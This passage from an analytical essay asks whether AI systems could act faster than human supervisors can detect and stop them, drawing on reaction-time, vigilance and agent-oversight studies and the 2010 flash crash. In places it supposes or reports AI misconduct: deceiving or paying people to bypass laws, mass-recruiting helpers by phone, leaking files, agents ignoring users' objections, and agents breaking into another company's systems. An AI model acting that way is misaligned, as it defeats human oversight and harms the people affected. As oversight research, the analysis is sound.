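operations a second for one user. This is about a quarter of the estimate for the brain, even though the chip writes 3,200 times as fast as a person reads. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands, so the quarter is very uncertain. It also measures the total amount of computation, most of which the brain does in parallel.

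The machine's advantage is much larger when measured in serial steps. Bostrom points out that anything the brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred sequential operations. If GPT-5.6 Sol took 200 steps per token, as in Erdil's example, it would complete 150,000 a second, more than a thousand times as many. But one step in a neural network may do more or less than one in a brain, and nobody has a reliable way to convert between them.

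People who have to supervise an AI system can avoid these conversions by timing whole tasks.

### Long reasoning uses up the gain

Current models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Suppose a problem takes a person ten minutes and a model needs 100,000 tokens of reasoning to solve it. At 50 tokens a second, the model takes 33 minutes. At 750 tokens a second, it takes a little over two minutes. At that speed it writes 140 times as fast as people read, but it solves the problem only 4.5 times as fast as the person.

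On Cerebras hardware, Kimi K2.6 took 5.6 seconds to handle a 10,000-token request with a 500-token answer, compared with 163.7 seconds on Kimi's own service. Averaged over those 5.6 seconds, which include processing the prompt and reasoning, the answer arrived at about 89 tokens a second, or 17 times reading speed.

Cerebras's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show a similar loss. OpenAI advertises Ultrafast mode as up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, but it finished GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks, only 5.6 times as fast. If the model generated tokens 14 times as fast throughout the test, about 12% of the original time was spent on something other than generating tokens. Even instant token generation would then have made the test less than nine times as fast. If the speedup in token generation was below 14 times, that share was smaller and the limit would be higher.

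Er also reports that the model answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist academic knowledge, in 11 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, about seven times as long, although by Cerebras's figures it generates tokens at one-eleventh the speed. Cerebras sells the faster hardware, but its results at least show that a lead in token speed can shrink over a whole task.

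A machine can match people at a task while thinking more slowly. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which ran on a supercomputer, was about as strong at chess as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. One participant in the discussion of Erdil's essay pointed out that programs on ordinary computers could also play at the level of top players, but only with orders of magnitude more time. Another thought such cases were rare, and that language models are so fast that they will usually be faster than people at anything they do better. That seems plausible for short answers, but it depends on how much reasoning the model needs.

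### Size and price

In Erdil's calculation, a model with half as many layers produces tokens twice as fast, but it will usually give worse answers. OpenAI made this trade-off in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of its programming model that it said could produce 1,000 tokens a second. Willison asked both versions to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The full model took much longer but drew a recognisable pelican on a bicycle, while the smaller one drew something like a duck merged with the bicycle. This is only one anecdote, but the table shows the same trade-off, as its fastest model is too small to compete with the leading ones.

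Large models are hard to speed up partly because fast memory takes up so much space. Each chip in Nvidia's rack holds about half a gigabyte, so Gemma 4 31B needs about 62 chips if each parameter takes one byte. A trillion parameters would need 2,000 chips, or nearly eight racks. *The Sol Also Rises*, a commentary from the summer of 2026, guesses that OpenAI designed GPT-5.6 Sol to fit on Cerebras's chips, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. The commentary also reports that early users found the model reliable and persistent but less intelligent than Claude Fable 5. Better chips can weaken the link between size and speed. On Cerebras hardware, Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, now runs about twenty times as fast as Erdil's example.

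Running a model faster also costs more. In February 2026, Anthropic offered a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast for six times the usual price. For most work, a customer would probably get more done for the same money by running six copies in parallel at the usual speed.

### Many copies at once

Running more copies of an AI system raises total output but doesn't make any one copy faster. In Erdil's example, producing one token takes 20 milliseconds, and the same GPUs can work on many other conversations in that time. A hundred conversations would give 5,000 tokens a second in total, but each user would still receive 50.

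Bostrom calls a system made of many cooperating minds a collective superintelligence. It works best on tasks that divide into parts, and communication between its members slows it somewhat. *Superintelligence 5* adds that a group may bring more varied knowledge and approaches to a problem, though a single fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

Running many copies of an AI system can substitute for running one copy faster when a task consists of independent attempts. Suppose each attempt to find a flaw in a program takes an hour and succeeds 1% of the time. One copy would need 100 hours on average, but a hundred copies would have a 63% chance of finding the flaw within the first hour. If the task is instead a calculation of 100 one-hour steps, each needing the previous result, a hundred copies would still take 100 hours.

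Even copies of an AI system that run at ordinary speed can produce more text than people can check. A thousand copies, each writing 50 tokens a second, produce about 2.25 million words a minute. About 9,500 people would have to read without a break to keep up.

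## How far fast thinking becomes fast action

A system that thinks fast may still act slowly, because most work includes some waiting. Even in computer work, GPT-5.6 Sol's speedup on whole tasks was much smaller than its speedup in generating text. Work that involves laboratories, building sites or other people usually includes much longer waits.

### Amdahl's law

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, so the whole trip takes 1.2 hours and is 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the store, so no vehicle could make the trip more than three times as fast.

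Gene Amdahl, an American computer designer, made this argument about computers in 1967. If a share p of a task's original time goes to work that becomes s times as fast, the whole task speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

However large s becomes, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p). For the shopping trip, p is two thirds and s is 10.

Even a little waiting limits how much faster a task gets when thinking speeds up greatly. If thinking takes up 99% of a task and becomes 100 times as fast, the whole task becomes about 50 times as fast. If thinking becomes 10,000 times as fast, the task becomes only about 99 times as fast. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a civilisation of minds a thousand times as fast as ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times as fast.

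Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same. In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, pointed out that people with faster computers often take on larger problems instead. Similarly, an AI system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person can do 500 days' worth of human thinking while it waits five days for cells to grow. The result arrives no sooner, but the system may plan a much better next experiment.

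### Machines, cells and patients

Several readers of Critch's argument about slow-motion people objected that a faster processor doesn't make anything else move faster. One gave the example of a military drone that normally waits for a person to confirm before it fires. Letting an AI decide removes that wait, but the drone still flies at its old speed. To fly 100 times as fast, it would need at least 10,000 times the energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of velocity. Similarly, a robot arm would need 10,000 times the acceleration to cover the same distance in a hundredth of the time, and the forces would tear an ordinary arm apart.

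This part of the objection follows from basic mechanics. A system could avoid this limit by using smaller or lighter machines, but somebody would first have to build them at the speed of existing machines.

Research on living things is slow too. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, guesses that they could make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. That is about a tenfold speedup from a far larger increase in thinking. He is very sceptical that they could do a century's work in one year. Experiments can take days or weeks on cells, months on animals and years on people, and many depend on the results of earlier ones.

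Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is an extreme case. Researchers settled on its genetic sequence within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, and the American regulator authorised it about eleven months later. Designing it instantly would have saved only about 1% of that time. Amodei thinks regulators could arguably have approved such vaccines in about two months, but that would have required changes to testing and approval.

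Better thinking can sometimes shorten a trial, though. Amodei argues that drug trials are slow in large part because most drugs barely work. A trial needs roughly four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large, so if an AI system designed a much more effective drug, the trial could use fewer patients. But finding out whether the drug causes harm years later would still take years.

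Thinking is also a poor substitute for waiting when the outcome is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow quickly. If the errors in a forecast double every day, measurements 1,000 times as precise extend the forecast by only about ten days. An AI has to wait to find out what happens after that, as a person would.

Amodei expects a tenfold gain partly because he thinks major discoveries have often had to wait for an insight. His example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that comes from the immune system of bacteria. He says scientists knew about that system from the 1980s but took 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. His account understates how much the discovery depended on experiments. Researchers reported the system's unusual DNA sequences in 1987, but no experiment confirmed that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007. Five years later, another team showed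 how to direct the system to cut a chosen piece of DNA. A better thinker might have proposed these experiments much earlier, but somebody would still have had to do them.

### Customers, employers and the law

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on how quickly people change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. Researchers have to invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and organisations have to learn to use those products. Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit.

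Their historical example is electricity, which had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Early figures for AI also show a gap between trying a technology and relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

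Narayanan and Kapoor also contrast AlphaZero's few hours of training with the development of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades. The cars improved through practice too, but mistakes on the road are dangerous, so developers had to limit how much harder each round of practice was than the last.

In a follow-up in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they warn against confusing a product's release with its use. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. They also argue that an AI system can't remove external limits by improving its own design, though they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement.

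This history is good evidence about how fast whole economies change. It is much weaker evidence about how fast one AI system can act once it has access to a company's files and accounts, because that doesn't depend on how many other companies use the system. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that superhuman speed is irrelevant to most work, because few tasks require fast reactions or long chains of calculation. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and keep control of the whole system. This is sensible when engineers know in advance what could go wrong quickly. But their argument is about whether speed helps someone do a task well, while a supervisor needs time to intervene. A lawyer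 can draft a contract without fast reactions, but anyone who wants to stop the contract has to act before the other party signs.

Laws are also least reliable as a limit on the AI systems that people most need to correct. Amodei lists laws, such as the requirement for clinical trials, among the things that will slow progress, but he assumes the AI system doesn't want to break them. A system that ignored the law could skip the trials. People who controlled the laboratory could still block it by refusing to cooperate, unless it could deceive or pay them.

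### Research with 900 times the labour

AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, so it seems a good candidate for a very large speedup. In March 2024, interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine a company with 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as the original. The company would have 900 times as much intellectual labour, while its computing power for experiments would keep growing at the recent rate.

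The researchers guessed that progress would be roughly 2 to 20 times as fast. The most cautious expected three years of progress to take two years and thirty years to take ten. The most optimistic expected sixty years of progress in three. Most said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, because testing a new training method often means training a model with it, and copies of the staff can't make that run finish sooner.

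Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what these guesses imply. If 900 times the labour makes research only twice as fast, about half the original time went to something that extra labour doesn't speed up. If the same increase makes research 20 times as fast, that share was about 5%.

The researchers disagreed most about how much computing power better thinking could save. One estimated that running experiments at a smaller scale would make them 5% faster, while another thought it would make them ten times as fast. Small experiments need little computing power, so a company with unlimited programmers could run many more of them. However, some methods work only in large models, so a company might wrongly abandon them after a small test. The researchers also disagreed about choosing experiments. One thought people already did this well, while another thought AI copies able to read the whole research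 literature might do it much better.

These are guesses by five people. Forethought found them through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The range from 2 to 20 is also too wide to conclude much from. Still, even the highest forecast was far below 900, in a field where researchers don't have to wait for patients or for cells to grow.

### Ways round a bottleneck

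Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a fast thinker would spend a slow experiment looking for ways to need fewer experiments or get the results sooner.

Suppose a project needs 20 cell experiments in a row, each with two days of thinking and five days of growth, for a total of 140 days. If thinking becomes 100 times as fast, the project still takes about 100 days. But if the extra thinking also lets the system plan five experiments to run at once, the project needs only four rounds and takes about 20 days. Most of the gain comes from reducing the number of rounds, which works only if the experiments in each round don't depend on one another.

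Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways to achieve such savings, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

Laboratories already run tests in parallel, such as when drug companies routinely try thousands of compounds at once on plates with hundreds of wells. Many quick, unreliable tests can also replace a slow, reliable one. If quick tests are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 25 tests will be right about 98% of the time.

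There is also good evidence that computation can replace some experiments. Developers train robots partly or entirely in simulation, and DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicts protein shapes that would otherwise take months or years to determine in a laboratory. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 shapes that scientists had already measured, and fields without such a record give a program less to learn from.

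Engineers sometimes avoid a wait by preparing for several outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares mention navigation satellites that carried two clocks, one adjusted for Einstein's theory and one not. In fact, a navigation satellite launched in 1977 had a correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. Because some people doubted it was needed, the engineers observed the uncorrected clock for about twenty days, found that Einstein was right and switched the correction on. They could prepare for both outcomes because they knew exactly which two were in dispute.

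Faster instruments have brought some of the largest gains, but they took time to build. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, only about 15% faster than planned. The cost of reading a genome has since fallen by several orders of magnitude, which is better evidence for their view, but researchers needed years to develop the new machines.

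Their most ambitious idea is a bacterium that makes many drugs and follows radio instructions from an AI, so that the AI no longer has to wait for laboratory staff. They don't estimate how long it would take to develop or how many experiments would fail along the way. They point out that engineers who build space probes do much more of their thinking in advance than software developers, because they can't keep launching new versions. But space probes still take years to build, and careful planning doesn't catch every error. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

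Amodei agrees that many bottlenecks will loosen as AI systems develop new methods and tools, so the disagreement is mainly about how soon. A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks Amodei describes cannot be bypassed. The doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a system could bypass them quickly.

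Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that almost nobody has tried to work this out for particular technologies. It proposes choosing a technology, stating how many AI workers there are and how fast they run, and then estimating how long they would need. It identifies only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. His estimate assumes the robots already exist, so it doesn't tell us how long the first ones would take to build.

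### From trades to buildings

The share of time spent waiting varies greatly between kinds of action. The table applies Amdahl's law to five imaginary cases in which an AI system thinks 100 times as fast as a person. The times are assumptions, and real cases vary widely.

| Action | Thinking time for a person | Waiting time | Total for the AI system | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial trade | 5 minutes | 0.1 seconds | 3.1 seconds | 97 times |
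| Software change with automatic tests | 4 hours | 20 minutes | 22 minutes | 12 times |
| Message that needs a reply | 10 minutes | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1.1 times |
| Cell experiment | 2 days | 5 days | 5 days | 1.4 times |
| New building | 6 months | 18 months | 18 months | 1.3 times |

For a supervisor, the total time a task takes matters more than the speedup from faster thinking. The message has the smallest speedup, but they have only two hours to intervene, compared with a year and a half for the building, where the speedup is slightly larger.

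How long a software change takes depends mostly on the organisation. A company that requires two people to review every change might take days to release one, while a system with full access to a server could make the same change in seconds. People can often restore software easily from a backup, but they can't undo the publication of a file once outsiders have seen it.

Messages can also be faster than the table suggests. If the system sends a secret file to a competitor, the harm doesn't depend on a reply. If it needs somebody's help, it can ask many people at once. One reader of Critch's argument imagined an AI system that phones thousands of people, gives each its full attention and hangs up on anyone it can't persuade. If one person in a hundred agrees, a thousand simultaneous calls would produce about ten helpers in the time of one conversation. The system could then hire people for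 physical tasks. Another reader replied that a plan involving so many people has many points of failure. Those people also work at human speed, and any of them may become suspicious.

Laboratory work and construction leave people the most time to notice and question a suspicious order or delivery.

### Where the speed premise holds

The premise that advanced AI systems will act faster than people can respond is strongest when a system already has the access it needs and can do harm entirely on computers. Its thinking may then be the slowest part of the task, so faster thinking translates almost directly into faster action. This requires no new scientific discovery, and slow adoption elsewhere in the economy doesn't prevent it.

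The premise is much weaker when a plan requires a series of new experiments, new factories or the cooperation of many people. Such a plan may take weeks or years even for a system that thinks thousands of times as fast as a person. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to expect some of these waits to shrink, but no good reason to expect them to shrink to minutes.

Many plans combine slow preparation with a fast final step. An AI system might need a year to get equipment installed in a power station but only a second to shut the station down. People who look only at how long the whole project takes would overestimate their chances of stopping the last step.

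Some waits also exist only because people choose to keep them. In the drone example, the owner can remove the pause for human confirmation without any new technology. One reader found this more worrying than reassuring, because people who delegate more decisions to AI gain an advantage over competitors who wait. An army that expects its enemy's drones to fire without confirmation has a reason to let its own do the same.

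## How long people take to notice and respond

A pause for human confirmation helps only if the person has time to understand what they are confirming. Reaction time covers very little of this. The whole response time is

R = detection + understanding + decision + action.

Correction can succeed only if R is shorter than H, the time until the harm becomes irreversible. Both are measured from when the problem starts, so R includes the time before anyone notices it.

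### Reflexes

Psychologists measure simple reaction time by asking people to press a button as soon as they see or hear something. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand, who clicked a mouse whenever a bull's eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the delays in the monitor and the mouse. Other large studies found averages from 233 to 397 milliseconds, and slower equipment may explain some of the difference.

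Woods and colleagues also used a finger-tapping test to measure how long each person took to start a movement. By subtracting that time, they estimated that people needed about 131 of the 231 milliseconds to detect the bull's eye. Age made little difference, adding about half a millisecond a year.

People react slightly faster to sounds than to sights. In *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances*, the healthy volunteers had a median reaction time of 250 milliseconds to sights and 209 milliseconds to sounds. A supervisor who replaced a flashing light with a buzzer might gain about 40 milliseconds.

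Reactions take longer when people have to choose between responses. *Information Theory and Cognition* describes an experiment from 1885, in which Merkel had people rest their fingers on ten keys and lift the one that matched the numeral they saw. In the twentieth century Hick and Hyman found that the time grows with the logarithm of the number of options, a result now called Hick's law. The form in recent use, which *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* gives alongside Hick's original, can be written as

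T = T₀ + a log₂ N,

where N is the number of options, T₀ is the time for seeing and moving, and a is the time added by each doubling of the options. Suppose T₀ is 0.25 seconds and a is 0.15. Choosing among eight options then takes 0.7 seconds. If the law held that far, choosing among 1,024 would take only 1.75 seconds.

Researchers disagree about how general the law is. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which the number of options made no difference to well-trained people. Part of the effect also comes from the design of the experiments, because each option comes up more often when there are fewer of them. When van 't Wout (2017) kept constant how often and how recently people had seen some of the stimuli, the effect for those stimuli shrank by about two thirds (*The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size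 effects*).

All this takes a supervisor a second or two at most. Hick's law also applies only to people who already know which response goes with which signal. An engineer deciding whether to shut down a payment system in the middle of the day must first predict what else will stop working, and Hick's law does not cover how long that takes.

### Taking back control of a car

Taking over from a car's self-driving feature is a more realistic test, because the driver has to look up, understand the traffic and act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies timed drivers from a warning or a visible hazard until they braked, steered or pressed a button.

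The average was 2.72 seconds, nearly twelve times the simple reaction time in New Zealand. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 76 metres in that time. The averages for the 520 groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers' times varied more, because averaging removes the differences within each group.

Drivers who were holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer to respond than those who were not. Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over. In the few studies that compared types of warning, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound than to a visual signal alone, compared with a gain of 40 milliseconds in the laboratory. People in a laboratory are already looking at the screen, while a driver who is reading may not see a warning light.

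Drivers also took longer to respond when they were given more time. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it reflects when people chose to act more than how fast they could act. Zhang and colleagues conclude that engineers should focus on giving drivers enough time, for instance by using sensors with a longer range.

These averages are a poor guide to safety, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and the averages leave out those who never reacted. Some drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered too hard. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Timing started at a warning or a visible hazard, so the figures don't include the time people need to notice a problem that nothing draws their attention to.

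### Watching for something rare

Someone who supervises a reliable system spends most of the time waiting. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments on how well people stay attentive while waiting, using tasks such as watching a clock-like pointer for an occasional double step. People missed more signals as time went on, with a clear decline after the first half hour. Later experiments, reviewed in *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), found that people also become slower to respond to the signals they do notice.

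The size of the decline depends on the task. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of monotonous work. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically comes within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it within the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth reduced or prevented the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on how well people were doing. Urging them to pay attention had no effect. A company could therefore keep its supervisors more alert by rotating them every half hour than by reminding them how important their work is.

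After more than 75 years, psychologists still disagree about what declines as watchers tire. Some early experiments suggested that they become worse at telling a signal from the background. Others suggested that they can still tell the difference but become less willing to report doubtful cases. A clearer display would help with the first problem, and a rule to report every doubt would help with the second. Klein and Feltmate discuss a third possibility, that people stop looking part of the time, which would be hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two.

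### Work that looks right

People can also miss a problem when they are looking directly at it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as editing files. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

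In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero. Many participants instead reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had results. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did at least one check beyond the required one in 65 of the 71 cases. In five cases, their own tests exposed the error but they didn't recognise it.

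Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. The longer time includes fixing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that looking longer would have been enough. Skill seems to matter, since advanced programmers resolved 57% of the errors and beginners 17%. Previous experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

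A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved half of the hidden errors that came immediately after a task with an obvious error, but only one in eleven when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the effect is real, rare errors are harder to catch when an agent is usually right.

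The low success rate matters for detection time, because a supervisor who misses a problem may not find it until a later check. Suppose somebody checks a system every T hours and each check has a probability p of revealing the problem. If the problem starts at a random moment between checks, the average delay before anyone detects it is

T(1/p − 1/2).

If hourly checks catch every error, the delay averages 30 minutes. If each check succeeds only 39% of the time (the share of errors that the programmers resolved), the delay averages about two hours. The two-hour estimate is optimistic because it assumes that each check is independent of earlier ones, and someone who has confidently approved faulty work will probably approve it again.

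### Reading and judging an agent's work

Once supervisors suspect a problem, they have to find out what the agent did. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 22,500 words in ten minutes, which would take about 95 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. At 750 tokens a second, ten minutes of output would take nearly 24 hours to read. People skim, and some of the text may be private reasoning that they never see, so these figures show only that nobody can supervise such a system by reading everything.

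*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured how long people take to judge an agent's answers when they can choose what to look at. Twelve employees of a large technology company examined records of an agent that had searched the web to answer questions. Half of the answers were wrong, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. With a standard display of the agent's steps and screenshots, participants took an average of 233 seconds to judge an answer and were right 73% of the time.

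The researchers then tried a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants took 221 seconds and were right 77% of the time, a small difference with so few people. The reported averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They were more confident in those mistakes with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 before. A soft limit of five minutes per question may have kept the times down.

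Agents often work faster than that. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn of its programming agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The tasks differ from those in the web study, but a person who needed 233 seconds to judge a median turn would take about five times as long as the agent did.

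New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but Anthropic had no way to count the times users should have interrupted and didn't. Some interruptions were also unrelated to errors, such as when the agent was slow.

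*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing finished work doesn't catch errors reliably, so people need to assess agents while they run. People would then notice problems sooner, but they would have to watch a mostly reliable system for long periods, which Mackworth's experiments suggest they do badly.

### Deciding and stopping

How long a decision takes depends mainly on who has the authority to make it. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer can decide in seconds, while an employee who needs a manager's permission may have to wait until morning.

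Response time also includes how long the agent takes to stop after a person intervenes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents involving AI agents, lists 25 cases in which an agent continued or escalated its mistaken actions after the user objected. In 17 others, which involved more independent agents, users tried to intervene but couldn't regain control. These are reported failures, so they don't show how often attempts to stop an agent succeed, but they do show that an objection in a chat window is not always enough.

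### A thousand agents for ten minutes

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each takes an action every five seconds. Together they take 200 actions a second. If people need ten minutes to stop them after a problem begins, the agents take

200 × 600 = 120,000

actions in the meantime. Let the ten minutes consist of five minutes to notice the problem, four to understand it, 50 seconds to decide and ten seconds to stop the agents. The table changes one part at a time.

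| Change | Response time | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | 120,000 |
| Reaction a quarter of a second faster | 9 minutes 59.75 seconds | 119,950 |
| Instant decision | 9 minutes 10 seconds | 110,000 |
| Understanding in two minutes | 8 minutes | 96,000 |
| Detection in ten seconds | 5 minutes 10 seconds | 62,000 |
| Stopping takes an hour | 1 hour 9 minutes 50 seconds | 838,000 |
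| Detection takes two hours | 2 hours 5 minutes | 1,500,000 |

If detection takes two hours, eliminating a person's reaction time would prevent about 50 of one and a half million actions. The number of actions also grows in proportion to the number of agents and to how often each one acts, so a company that doubled its agents would have to halve its response time to keep the total the same.

An alarm could make detection much faster, but people would have to check its false alarms. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes this problem among network-security analysts, who sift through many alerts, most of them false. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitoring program flags 99% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 120,000 actions, it would flag about 12 harmful and 1,200 harmless ones.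 At 233 seconds per alert, one person would need 78 hours to check them all.

Frequent human checks would be even more demanding. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If the company followed this practice, each agent would need a check every 50 seconds, and 1,000 agents would need 20 checks a second. At 233 seconds per check, the company would need about 4,700 people checking at any given time.

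Whether ten minutes is fast enough depends on H. Ten minutes would be enough to stop a plan that can't do permanent damage until somebody replies to a message two hours later, but far too slow to stop a financial trade that an AI system plans and completes in three seconds. Even a driver's response time of 2.72 seconds would leave almost no margin for stopping the trade.

The 120,000 actions are chances for something to go wrong, but most would probably be harmless or easy to reverse. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 960 of the 120,000 actions would be irreversible, and most of those would do no harm either. The rate is uncertain because Claude itself classified the actions, and it would be much higher for agents that only send emails.

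A small risk per action can add up. If each action independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 11% over 120,000 actions and 78% over 1.5 million. But the risks may not be independent. A thousand copies of the same model that receive the same faulty instruction could all make the same mistake in their next action, within five seconds.

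## Cases in which fast systems outran the people in charge

Some of the best-documented failures of human correction come from financial markets, because traders handed decisions to fast computer programs long before companies ran AI agents. The programs in these cases followed fixed rules and learned nothing, so the cases show the effects of speed without quick learning. The 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers involves both speed and quick learning.

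### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), came out almost five months later. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary.

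Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. From about 1 p.m. in New York, automatic pauses in trading in individual shares became much more common than usual. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen 55% since the morning.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, in which people entered some of the orders by hand, had taken the company more than five hours.

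High-frequency traders, firms whose computers can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began selling them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In about 15 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, 49% of a total of about 55,000, but increased their holdings by only about 200. Under the 9% rule, the total trading in those 15 seconds added roughly 5,000 contracts to what the program would try to sell over the next minute. The price fell another 1.7% in those 15 seconds.

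At 2:45:28, a safeguard in the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that the E-mini fell 5.1% in the 13 minutes after the sale began and rose 6.4% in the next 23.

Nobody could have worked out what was happening in five seconds, since the average driver needs more than half that time just to take over from a self-driving feature. The mutual fund's program also kept selling after the pause, and it sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts by about 2:51, while the price was climbing. The pause therefore seems to have helped by giving buyers time to place orders rather than by removing the seller. The timing makes it likely that the pause helped, though one case can't prove that the price would otherwise have kept falling.

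For individual shares, the worst came after 2:45. Many firms had programmed their trading systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could work out whether the prices were real or a data error, how much the firm might lose, and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Some staff feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand but couldn't keep up with the volume, which had risen nearly tenfold.

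So many firms had stopped trading at once that some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchange's pause had stopped and restarted E-mini trading for everyone at the same time, but the firms' own pauses removed buyers from a market that stayed open. By about 3 p.m., people had checked their data and resumed trading, and most prices were back to normal.

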